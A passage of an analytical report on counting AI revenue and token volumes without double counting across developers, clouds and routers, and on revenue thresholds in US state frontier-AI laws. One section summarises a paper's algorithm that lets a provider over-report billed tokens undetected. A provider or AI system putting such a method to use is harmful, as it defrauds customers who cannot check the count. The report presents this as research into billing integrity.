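Dubach's floor for the entire industry is also out of date, because the third-quarter revenue in Anthropic's prospectus, annualised, is about as much on its own, at $67.8 billion. He says the floor could be off by 30% in either direction, and estimates that another $15–25 billion of AI revenue is missing because companies such as Google don't disclose it. His paper is still useful because he shows enough of the arithmetic for a reader to find these errors, but I would not quote the $123 billion as a measure of what customers spend.

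### What the clouds' AI figures include

The three largest clouds publish very different things, and none of the figures measures sales of the cloud's own AI alone.

| Company | Latest figure | Other developers' models | Compute sold to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI run rate of $37 billion, January–March 2026 | OpenAI's models on Azure | Probably included, mostly to OpenAI |
| Amazon | AI run rate above $15 billion, January–March 2026 | Claude and others on Bedrock | Probably included, mostly to Anthropic |
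| Google | No AI figure; Google Cloud earned $30.7 billion in July–September 2026 | Claude | Included, notably to Anthropic |

Microsoft's figure is unrelated to Menlo's $37 billion and also covers Microsoft's Copilot assistants. It had grown 123% in a year, according to Verdict's *Microsoft reports 23% increase in net income for Q3 FY26 to $31.8bn*. In October 2026 the company gave Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). However, Azure includes a lot of ordinary cloud computing.

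Microsoft's regulatory filing that month showed that it received $10 billion from OpenAI between July and September, and $24.1 billion in the year to June, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. These are among the few published payments between two companies in the chain. Anyone adding Microsoft's revenue to OpenAI's should subtract them, along with the royalty Microsoft pays OpenAI on Azure sales, but neither company appears to publish that amount.

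Microsoft did not divide the $10 billion between cloud services and its share of OpenAI's revenue. If that share is 20%, as TechCrunch reports, it comes to at most about $2.5 billion a quarter on OpenAI's October run rate of $50 billion. The other $7.5 billion would mostly be computing capacity. If Microsoft records that amount under Azure, it makes up more than a fifth of Azure's revenue.

Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter fiercely critical of AI spending, estimated in spring 2026 that OpenAI supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. It based this partly on a calculation for early 2025, which it extended to 2026. Microsoft's later filing gives the estimate some support, because the $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI is 65% of Microsoft's $37 billion AI run rate. But this compares a full year's revenue with a run rate, and it assumes that Microsoft counts everything OpenAI pays it as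 AI revenue.

The estimates for Amazon are less reliable. Dubach attributes about $7 billion of Amazon's $15 billion AI run rate to sales of Claude. Where's Your Ed At attributes about $12 billion to Anthropic's own spending on AWS, assuming that an earlier figure of $6.2 billion a year had doubled. Together these come to $19 billion, which is more than the whole run rate, so either at least one estimate is too high or they partly count the same money.

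Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). That revenue includes subscriptions to Workspace, Google's email and office software, and the computing capacity Anthropic rents. Dubach guesses that Google Cloud's AI sales were running at $10–15 billion a year in early 2026, but Google has disclosed little that outsiders could use to check this.

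### When an investor's money comes back as sales

Critics often describe the clouds' AI revenue as circular, which is a different complaint from double counting. Suppose a cloud invests $5 billion in a developer, which spends it on renting the cloud's machines. The cloud records $5 billion of revenue for the machines it provided. The developer records no revenue from the investment, because money raised by selling shares is not revenue. The $5 billion therefore appears only once in the industry's total.

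Critics ask whether the developer would have bought so much without the investor's money, and deduplication doesn't settle that. The sales might stop if the investment did, so anyone judging how long the revenue will last should discount it. A statistician measuring this year's sales still has no reason to remove it.

The size of the deals gives some idea of how much invested money can return to the investor as revenue. Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump* reports that Microsoft invested $5 billion in Anthropic as part of a deal for Anthropic to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, which promised to buy an additional $250 billion. Microsoft's investments could pay for about a sixth of Anthropic's commitment and a twentieth of OpenAI's. The rest has to come from customers, other investors or lenders.

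Where's Your Ed At goes further and argues that the clouds' sales to these developers aren't real demand. That seems wrong for Anthropic, whose customers paid it nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The worry is more serious for OpenAI, which paid Microsoft $10 billion in a quarter when its sales were running at no more than about $12.5 billion. It also had to pay staff and other suppliers, so investors are very likely covering part of the bill.

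A total can also mistakenly include backlog and gains on shares. Backlog is sales that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet made. Microsoft's stood at $625 billion at the end of 2025, with about 45% of it tied to OpenAI. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Reports Strong Q4 as Azure Crosses $100 Billion, Revenue Rises 18%* reports a $3.2 billion gain on Microsoft's stake in Anthropic, which raised Microsoft's profit but did not come from sales to customers.

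### Revenue as an indicator of AI progress

Some forecasters use revenue as evidence of how useful AI has become. You and Bye track the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. This sum contains little double counting, because both companies are developers and neither is a major supplier to the other. Adding Microsoft's or Cursor's revenue would introduce much more double counting.

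An error that is always the same proportion of the true figure doesn't change the growth rate. If the published figure is always twice the true one, the starting and ending figures are both doubled, so the ratio between them stays the same. On a logarithmic chart, the line is higher but has the same slope.

The error does matter when forecasting the date revenue will reach a particular level. If revenue grows by a factor of *g* each year and the count is too high by a factor of *k*, the forecast date is too early by ln *k* / ln *g* years. With revenue tripling each year, using the $205 from the first table instead of the $100 makes the forecast about eight months too early. Comparisons with the size of the economy also require value added, because GDP is a total of value added.

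Double counting distorts growth rates when the double-counted share of revenue changes. Partner fees rose from about 8% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 to about 17% in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic grew from less than a third of the combined run rate to more than half. Removing the fees lowers You and Bye's figures to roughly $29 billion and $94 billion, which reduces growth from 3.5 times to 3.2 times. They mention the accounting difference, and on these numbers it doesn't threaten their conclusion that growth has been extraordinarily fast.

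A sudden change of method distorts growth estimates more. A forecaster who used the $70 billion figure for OpenAI before Axios corrected it would have calculated growth of 75% since August, instead of about 25%.

Even an accurate count of revenue would be an imperfect measure of AI progress. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for a while if AI models stopped improving, because many potential customers have yet to adopt them. They also mention a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research. Anyone who fits a model like this to developers' revenue has to keep using that measure, because switching to a deduplicated industry total or to the clouds' figures would change the forecast even if nothing about AI had changed.

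## Counting tokens when developer, host and router each report them

Revenue is hard to compare because accounting rules can let one company record all of a sale and another only a fraction of it. Token counts avoid this problem, but the developer, the cloud that runs the model and the router that passed on the request can each report the same token. Published volumes rarely include enough detail to show whether this has happened.

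### What the published volumes cover

Google publishes the most regular series. Its APIs for "first-party" models (Google's own, such as Gemini) were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The figure should exclude Claude, which Google also hosts, but include Gemini requests that arrive through a router, because the router uses those APIs.

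Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) also gives a much larger figure for May, over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month "across our surfaces", which seems to mean all its products. This was up from about 480 trillion a year earlier. In May 2026, the APIs were handling roughly 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 820 trillion in a 30-day month. If the larger figure includes API traffic, as seems likely, the APIs account for about a quarter of it, and adding the two figures would count that traffic twice.

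The best recent figure for Microsoft is a count of large customers. The investor Tunguz writes on his blog that Microsoft expected more than 250 customers to process over 1 trillion tokens each in a year. Together they would process more than 250 trillion, and Microsoft's total could be far higher. Azure sells OpenAI's models, so some of these tokens would also count toward OpenAI's total, which OpenAI does not appear to publish regularly.

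Tunguz compares Microsoft's figure with Google's statement that nearly 350 customers each process more than 100 billion tokens, and suggests that Microsoft's largest customers use far more. But the Google statement, as he quotes it, doesn't specify a time period. If the figure is monthly, Google's threshold equals 1.2 trillion tokens a year, which is higher than Microsoft's. Google's figures from May support the monthly reading, because by then over 375 of its cloud customers had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in twelve months. Tunguz also describes 430 trillion tokens as Google's annualised API volume, but his starting rate of 10 billion a minute produces that many in a month.

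OpenRouter counts the tokens its customers send to each model every week. The models all belong to other companies, so all of these tokens could also appear in the figures of whichever developer or host ran the model. Yang's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* reports that Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter in the first two weeks of March 2026. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model, so their preferences are weak evidence about which country's models the rest of the world uses.

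China's National Data Administration estimated that the country processed over 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 and 100 trillion at the end of that year, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) reports that an official blue book released in November still used the March figure.

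Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) reports a much higher estimate from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute. CAICT put usage at about 500 trillion tokens a day in June, nearly four times the December level. That implies at least 125 trillion a day in December, compared with the agency's 100 trillion. If the two bodies used the same method, daily usage in June must have reached about 3.6 times its March level, after growing by 40% in the previous three months. Growth that fast is possible, but CAICT is at least as likely to be counting more services, so combining the two bodies' figures into one growth curve would be unsound.

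The agency's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Its total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens for 2025 averages 58 trillion a day. If daily usage had risen in a straight line from 1 trillion to 100 trillion, the average would have been about 50 trillion, and with constant percentage growth it would have been only about 21 trillion. Either much of the growth came early in the year or the annual total covers more than the daily figures do. It's also unclear whether the national figure counts a request once or twice when one company's cloud runs another company's model.

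| Publisher | Latest figure | Period | What it covers | Whose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (APIs) | Nearly 32 billion a minute | July–September 2026 | Use through Google's model APIs | Its own |
| Google (all products) | Over 3.2 quadrillion a month | May 2026 | "Across our surfaces" | Probably its own |
| Microsoft | Over 250 customers above 1 trillion a year each | Projection from around the start of 2026 | Large customers only | Probably its own and others' |
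| OpenAI | No regular total | – | – | – |
| OpenRouter | Chinese models ahead of American ones | First two weeks of March 2026 | Requests sent through OpenRouter | Others' |
| National Data Administration | Over 140 trillion a day | March 2026 | China | All developers', apparently |
| CAICT | About 500 trillion a day | June 2026 | China | All developers', apparently |

Ranking the rows would be a mistake, even after converting them all to tokens per day, because one covers a single company's own models, another covers a country, and the Microsoft row isn't a total.

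### Why a token is not a fixed unit

Even if two companies covered the same products over the same period, their tokens might not be equivalent. Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens for a model to process. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives the example of "Damascus", which can be one token or four ("Da", "ma", "s", "cus"). Languages other than English tend to need more tokens for the same text. A developer that changes its tokenizer can therefore report a higher volume without processing any more text.

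Token totals also combine input and output, and the ratio between them varies by task. The FinOps Foundation gives indicative ranges of 10 to 20 input tokens per output token for analysing documents, and one or two for writing content.

If many requests begin with the same instructions, the company running the model can cache its work on that text and reuse it. The FinOps Foundation puts the discount for cached input tokens at 50–90%, because they need less computing. A company that counts cached tokens in full will report a much larger volume than one that leaves them out, even if their chips do the same work.

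Many models also generate reasoning tokens, intermediate steps that the customer often can't see but usually pays for. Images and video have no words to split, so each developer chooses its own rule for converting them into tokens. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst, told Global Times that making a short drama with AI can take far more tokens than drafting an article.

AI agents further weaken the link between tokens and users. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) points out that one instruction to an agent can set off several calls to a model. The FinOps Foundation puts a session of simple questions at 500 to 2,000 tokens and an agent's session at 10,000 to more than 200,000. If the same people held the same number of sessions but switched from simple questions to agents, their token use could grow to between 5 and 400 times its earlier level.

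Companies in the same chain can also count a single request differently. If a connection fails and a router sends the request again, models may process the input twice although the customer receives one answer. An application can also save an answer and return it to the next person who asks something similar, so no model processes the second request. The FinOps Foundation estimates that saved answers can handle 20–50% of requests when the questions are repetitive.

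Tokens sold also differ from tokens processed. In November 2026 a Chinese livestreamer and an Alibaba executive sold 100,000 monthly memberships to an AI office tool in half an hour, which Global Times equates to about 2 trillion tokens. That is 20 million tokens per member, and any that members don't use won't be processed.

### The incentive to report too many tokens

A customer who pays by the token usually has to trust the seller's count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* examines this problem for a cloud service that charges for each token a model produces. The customer sees the finished text, but only the provider knows how the model split it into tokens. If the model produced "Damascus" as one token, the provider could report four and charge four times as much for the same word.

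To show that this is practical, the researchers built an algorithm that would let a provider over-report tokens profitably without raising suspicion. They also proved that the incentive disappears only if providers charge by the character. "Damascus" has eight characters however the model splits it. Charging by the character would also reduce the extra amount that speakers of other languages pay because their text splits into more tokens.

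The algorithm is a proof of concept and isn't evidence that any particular provider overcharges. A provider caught overcharging would risk losing customers and being sued, which may outweigh the gain. Charging by the character wouldn't solve the problem of hidden reasoning, because a customer who can't see the text can't count its characters either.

The finding matters because most published volumes have no independent check. A router's records, though kept by another company, don't provide one if the router copies the token count that the host sends back with each answer. The two sets of records will then agree even when the host's count is wrong.

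### Getting from 15 billion tokens back to 10 billion

Suppose a developer's models process 10 billion tokens in a month. The developer handles 6 billion of them itself and a cloud handles the other 4 billion, including 1 billion that reached the cloud through a router. All three companies publish accurate totals.

| Route | Developer's report | Cloud's report | Router's report | Who ran the model |
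|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the developer | 6 billion | – | – | Developer |
| Through the cloud | 3 billion | 3 billion | – | Cloud |
| Through the router, then the cloud | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | Cloud |
| Total | 10 billion | 4 billion | 1 billion | |

The three reports add up to 15 billion tokens because the tokens used by the cloud's direct customers appear in two of them and those used by the router's customers appear in all three.

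An outsider with only the three totals can't correct this, because the true total could be anywhere between 10 billion and 15 billion. If the developer had left cloud usage out of its 10 billion, and the router had sent its requests to other companies, nothing would overlap and the total would be 15 billion.

The most reliable solution is to credit each token to the company that ran the model. The developer then reports 6 billion tokens, the cloud 4 billion and the router none, for a total of 10 billion. Each company has to supply only one extra number, how many of the tokens in its total were processed by models it ran itself, and nobody has to disclose a customer's prompts.

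Counting by developer also gives 10 billion, and the outsider doesn't need figures from the cloud or the router. But it works only if developers know about all the usage of their models, which they may not on Bedrock or with open weights. If the developer reported only the 6 billion tokens it ran, and the cloud reported only models it had trained itself, the sum would be 7 billion, including the router's 1 billion, and would miss the 3 billion from the cloud's direct customers.

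Someone who wanted to check the totals, or divide them by model, would need more detailed records:

- the companies that trained the model, ran it and sent the bill;
- the model's name and version;
- the company that passed on the request, if there was one;
- the numbers of input, cached, output and reasoning tokens;
- the date, and an identifier for the request that every company in the chain keeps.

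The identifier makes it possible to match the router's record of a request to the cloud's record. It would also show when a router sent the same request twice.

### Two standards for recording usage

The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification, or FOCUS, could supply many of these details. The FinOps Foundation created it so that companies could compare technology bills from different sellers in one format. It has separate columns for who offers the service (the service provider), whose infrastructure it runs on (the host) and who sends the bill (the invoice issuer). Some clouds already report token usage in FOCUS files, but the current version, 1.4, has no columns designed for AI.

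The draft of version 1.5, which the FinOps Foundation expects to ratify in December 2026, would let a bill name the model, its version and its developer, even when the customer bought the model through a cloud. It would also separate input tokens from output tokens and cached tokens from uncached ones, and could record which user or API key caused a charge.

In the example, these columns would identify the developer of all 10 billion tokens and the cloud that hosted 4 billion of them. An analyst could still count the router's 1 billion twice, because they would appear on the cloud's bill to the router and, if the router also used FOCUS, on the router's bills to its customers. Both entries could name the cloud as host, but the invoice issuers would differ, so the analyst could keep the cloud's entry and drop the router's.

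But FOCUS describes only charges, so it omits free plans and developers' internal use. Version 1.5 won't have columns for reserved capacity or reasoning tokens. Each customer has only its own bills, so an industry total would require the sellers to pool their data.

GitHub's *Effective Tokens Specification* (2026) weights tokens by type and by model. GitHub designed it to measure the work done by AI agents that call several models, and explicitly excluded billing. An ordinary input token counts as 1, a cached one as 0.1, and an output or reasoning token as 4. The software then multiplies the weighted total by a number that reflects how much computing the model needs compared with a reference model.

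For example, a request might have 1,000 input tokens (800 of them cached), 200 output tokens and 300 reasoning tokens. The 200 uncached input tokens count as 200, the cached ones as 80, the output tokens as 800 and the reasoning tokens as 1,200. The total is 2,280 before the adjustment for the model.

The specification, written partly to prevent double counting, warns against counting cached tokens as both ordinary input and cached input. Its weighted formula avoids this, but its formula for the raw total appears to count them twice, because it adds cached input to all input even though a later passage defines cached tokens as part of the input. For the same request, the raw total comes to 2,300 tokens instead of 1,500.

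GitHub's most useful idea for tracing usage is to give each model call an identifier and record which earlier call triggered it. If the details of a call are missing, the software enters zero and attaches a warning, so nobody mistakes unknown usage for no usage. But the records cover a single automated task and name only the model. They have no field for its host, so they would not show that the router and the cloud in the example had handled the same request.

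GitHub withdrew the standard on June 5, 2026, about two months after publishing it. It now prefers AI Credits, which are worth one US cent each and based on what model providers charge. Credits are easier to budget with, but they depend on prices again, so if a provider halved its prices, the same work would use half as many credits.

No regulator appears to use either standard. The Chinese government does treat tokens as an official statistic. Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, has called them "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand" (Fortune, 2026), and at an industry fair in Guiyang he described them as a yardstick for metering, pricing and trading AI services (Xing, 2026). These economic uses don't require the agency to know which company should be held responsible for a particular request.

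### What token volume can show about risk

Token volume is most informative when one company counts the same products in the same way over time. Google's API series, for instance, is good evidence that customers are giving its models much more to process. A sudden jump in one application's token count can also be a warning sign. The FinOps Foundation's list of common causes includes agents stuck in loops and malicious inputs, but also harmless changes such as switching to a different model.

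The total number of tokens is a poor measure of danger. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) notes that China's figure of 500 trillion tokens a day measures processing, not the number of users or models. A request for help with a cyberattack may take a few thousand tokens, far fewer than a harmless video.

Access restrictions can even leave the most capable models processing fewer tokens than weaker ones. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, its chief executive called it the company's strongest frontier model, but Google initially limited access to a group of trusted cyber defenders, Rijo reports. Because Google considered Carbon risky, the model probably accounted for only a tiny share of the company's tokens during that period. A regulator that started with the models processing the most tokens would have examined Carbon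 among the last.

Counting the same tokens more than once can also distort safety statistics when researchers use the total to calculate incident rates. If the developer in the example recorded 30 serious incidents, the true rate would be 3 per billion tokens. Dividing by the three companies' combined 15 billion would give 2 per billion, making the models look a third safer than they are.

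## Revenue thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. The laws apply to models based on training compute, and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of them uses token counts. If customers spend $700 million a year on a developer's models through a cloud, the developer could be above or below the revenue threshold, depending on whether it records the full amount as revenue or only its own share.

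### Which developers the laws cover

California's SB 53 (2025) came first, and New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started training such a model.

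In California and New York, the developer must also have used that much compute itself, or intend to. So a bank that fine-tunes Claude on its own data presumably doesn't become a frontier developer. Hosts and routers don't either, unless they train their own frontier model. When AWS runs Claude for a customer, Anthropic has the duties that apply to Claude.

California's law defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates collectively", had more than $500 million in "annual gross revenues" in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording. The engrossed bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differs only in its commas and in writing the amount in figures. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier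 AI*, a law firm's summary, describes the signed Act in the same terms.

None of the three laws limits the revenue that counts toward its threshold to AI products or in-state sales, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model could meet the threshold through grocery sales alone.

| Duty | Who has it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers | Since 2026 | From 2027 | From 2027 |
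| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large only | Since 2026 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for new models | Large only | Since 2026 | From 2027 | From 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large only | Usually quarterly | Usually quarterly | Usually quarterly |
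| Register and help pay for oversight | Large only | – | From 2027 | From 2027 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large only | – | – | From 2028 |

Revenue also affects enforcement. In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but is not subject to these penalties.

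Both states have a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current registration. Neither law defines a large frontier model. The penalty probably applies only to large frontier developers, because only they have to register. Read alone, though, the clause could also cover a cloud that runs a model for an unregistered developer.

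### What "gross revenues" means when a cloud makes the sale

Suppose two laboratories each sell their models only through a cloud. In 2027 customers pay $700 million for each laboratory's models, and the cloud keeps half. The first laboratory is the principal under ASC 606, the US accounting rule for revenue, so it books $700 million of revenue and $350 million of expenses. The second is an agent, or licenses its model to the cloud, so it books $350 million of revenue. In 2028 only the first is a large frontier developer, although both had the same sales to customers and kept the same amount after the cloud's share.

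The word "gross" doesn't determine which figure counts. Gross revenue ordinarily means what a company earns before subtracting its costs. The second laboratory can truthfully call $350 million its gross revenue because it has subtracted none of its own costs from that figure.

The most natural reading of "revenue" is probably the revenue in the company's accounts. Companies already calculate this figure, and auditors check it for many of them. But this reading makes a developer's safety duties depend on its contracts with clouds.

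A regulator could instead count everything customers paid, which would put both laboratories above the threshold. That reading works badly for a licensor because it credits them with the cloud's money, and the licensor may not know the amount.

Counting only the money that reaches the developer would put both laboratories below the threshold. California's stated aims give this reading some support, since the legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and each laboratory has the same $350 million to pay for compliance. For the first laboratory, though, the cloud's fee is an ordinary business cost, and a test of gross revenue isn't supposed to subtract costs.

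None of the three laws defines "gross revenues", though all of them define "property" (as tangible or intangible property). No regulation or official guidance appears to define the term either. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from November 2026, advises companies to document their affiliates' revenue but gives no method for measuring it. The official guidance it cites concerns registration and filing deadlines.

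New York is the most likely of the three states to define the term, because its law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which could act without going back to the legislature. California's Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a large frontier developer, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The engrossed Illinois bill lets a state agency design the registration form but has no general rulemaking clause like New York's.

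Until one of the states answers the question, each developer initially decides for itself whether it is above the threshold. If it decides it isn't, it doesn't register, and the state may never see the calculation. Even companies that register don't have to state their revenue unless the regulator requires it on the form. New York and Illinois will publish lists of registered developers, so outsiders could notice that a well-known company is missing, but if the company is private, they may have no way to tell whether it should be listed.

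Under the accounts reading, a developer near the threshold could avoid the extra duties by making the cloud the seller, but it would then have to report half as much revenue to investors. Investors have paid close attention to the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounting, so many developers would probably rather report the higher figure and accept the duties.

### Affiliates, owners and investors

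All three laws define an affiliate as a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Control can be indirect, through a chain of other companies.

A laboratory that trains a frontier model and has $5 million of revenue is therefore a large frontier developer if it belongs to a carmaker with $50 billion. The same applies if an investment fund controls both the laboratory and a hotel chain with $600 million of revenue. If affiliates' revenue didn't count, a large company could avoid the extra duties by putting its AI research in a subsidiary that sells nothing.

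A cloud that buys a minority stake normally doesn't become an affiliate, because it doesn't control the developer. Microsoft's $5 billion investment in Anthropic doesn't by itself add Microsoft's revenue to Anthropic's. Anthropic is far above the threshold on its own, but for a small laboratory with a large cloud investor, the question of control could decide whether the extra duties apply.

The laws don't define control. Federal securities regulations, which describe affiliates in almost the same words, define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other means. If a court applied that definition, a cloud provider that owned 30% of a laboratory might still control it, for example by having the right to appoint most of its board. A contract to supply chips would not normally be enough, even if the laboratory couldn't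 operate without them.

Registration in New York and Illinois will give regulators some of the ownership information they need. A private developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A developer with publicly traded shares must list only owners of 50% or more, so its filing need not include a large minority shareholder.

The affiliate rule can also cause double counting. Suppose a laboratory charges its parent company $300 million for a model, and the parent sells access to customers for $400 million. The two companies' separate revenues add up to $700 million, but consolidated accounts, which treat the group as one company, cancel the internal sale and show $400 million. If neither company has other revenue, the laboratory is above the threshold on the first figure and below it on the second. "Collectively" could describe either calculation.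 The consolidated figure is the better measure of the group's size, because customers paid only $400 million.

If a large company buys a small laboratory in June, the laws don't specify whether the buyer's revenue from the previous year immediately counts toward the laboratory's total. The wording seems to allow it, since the buyer is now an affiliate and had that revenue. If so, the laboratory would become a large frontier developer on the day of the sale.

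### Where the accounting method changes the answer

The largest developers have more than $500 million in revenue under any counting method. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was more than $4 billion after subtracting the clouds' fees, OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion in October 2026, and Google Cloud alone earns about $30 billion a quarter. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* names all three companies as likely targets of the Illinois law, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have to register in New York.

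If the clouds keep a share *s* of what a smaller developer's customers spend, the developer's own part reaches $500 million when customers spend $500 million ÷ (1 − *s*). When spending is between $500 million and that amount, the developer is above the threshold only if it books the full price rather than just its own part.

| Share of all customer spending kept by clouds | Customer spending at which the method matters |
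|---|---|
| 8%, as for Anthropic in 2025 | $500 million to about $540 million |
| 17%, the most it could have been for Anthropic in early 2026 | $500 million to about $600 million |
| 50%, as in the example | $500 million to $1 billion |
| 80%, if all sales were on terms like OpenAI's with Azure | $500 million to $2.5 billion |

On terms like Anthropic's, the range is narrow, and few developers are likely to be in it in any given year. It is wide only for a developer that depends heavily on clouds that keep a large share of the revenue.

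A fast-growing developer may pass through the range in a single year, but its accounting could still delay its obligations by a year. Suppose customers spend $700 million on its models in 2027 and $2.1 billion in 2028, and the clouds keep half. If the developer books the full price, it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028. If it books only its own half, its revenue is $350 million in 2027 and $1.05 billion in 2028, so it does not become one until January 2029. Throughout 2028, it would not have to publish a safety framework, report on the risks of its internal use or, in Illinois, pay for an audit.

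The laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, which can delay coverage of a fast-growing developer regardless of how it books its cloud sales. A developer that earned $400 million in 2027 and then grew 14-fold, as Anthropic recently did in a year, would earn $5.6 billion in 2028 but would not become a large frontier developer until January 2029. Run-rate revenue would show the growth sooner.

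New York requires large developers to register by January 1, 2027, the day its law takes effect, and uses their 2026 revenue to determine whether they are large. A company near the threshold would have to estimate its revenue before it has closed its books for the year. Illinois allows more time for its audit requirement, which starts on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

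### Reasons for and against a revenue test

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute for such models in total. Sharing revenue with clouds would not have affected that test, because it was based on training costs rather than revenue.

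Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She negotiated a switch to California's revenue test, and in a statement carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* she called the result a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states. A developer operating in all three states can now use one revenue calculation, though nobody has settled how to do it for cloud sales.

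The main argument for a revenue test is that it protects small companies from costs they can't easily afford. Writing a safety framework and hiring an auditor take up a much larger share of income at a company with $50 million of revenue than at Google. The affiliate rule fits this purpose, because a laboratory with a rich owner can pay these costs. Outsiders can also check revenue more easily than training compute, at least when the developer publishes audited accounts.

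Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, trained a frontier model and used it only for its own research would have no revenue from customers. Unless an affiliate's revenue put it above the threshold, it would not have to send any state its assessments of the risks of internal use. A developer that gave away its model's weights could also have little revenue while thousands of companies ran the model.

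California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

The smaller developers do have some duties, which weakens the objection. They must publish basic information about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the basic information includes details like the release date, supported languages and intended uses, not safety test results. A state could therefore learn of a serious incident without having seen how the developer assessed the danger.

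The compute test leaves another gap, which New York's amendment widened. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the original law also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The amended law doesn't mention distillation. A distilled model that took less than 10^26 operations to train may not count as a frontier model, in which case its developer's revenue doesn't matter.

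The revenue test will probably matter more as training becomes cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful when Illinois passed its law. Some of those models will presumably come from companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Lawmakers will then have to decide whether to protect small developers of frontier models or watch them more closely.

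### Federal law

A federal law could replace all three revenue tests. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order doesn't repeal the state laws, and the agencies would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that the administration also wants comprehensive federal AI legislation to replace separate state rules. When Illinois passed its law in July 2026, McDonald Hopkins still described federal action on AI regulation as absent.

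A federal law that left the state laws in force would not necessarily remove the revenue test. New York's regulator can let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule for incident reports, but the state law's other duties would still apply. Illinois can accept compliance with federal requirements as compliance with its whole Act if those requirements include equivalent incident reporting and independent audits.

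A commentator in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* suggests the states' approach could provide the "bones of a consensus approach" for federal legislation. If Congress copied the $500 million test without defining gross revenues, the laboratories with $700 million in cloud sales would face the same uncertainty nationwide.

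## Training compute under the EU AI Act

For developers of powerful models, the main test in the EU's AI Act is how much compute went into training the model. The Act has no revenue threshold for them, so regulators don't have to decide which company's accounts a cloud sale belongs in. A laboratory with few customers can therefore have the heaviest duties, and a cloud that earns billions from other companies' models may have none of them. But training compute can also be hard to attribute, because training one model can contribute to another, and several companies may train, modify, host and sell more or less the same model.

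### The 10^25 presumption

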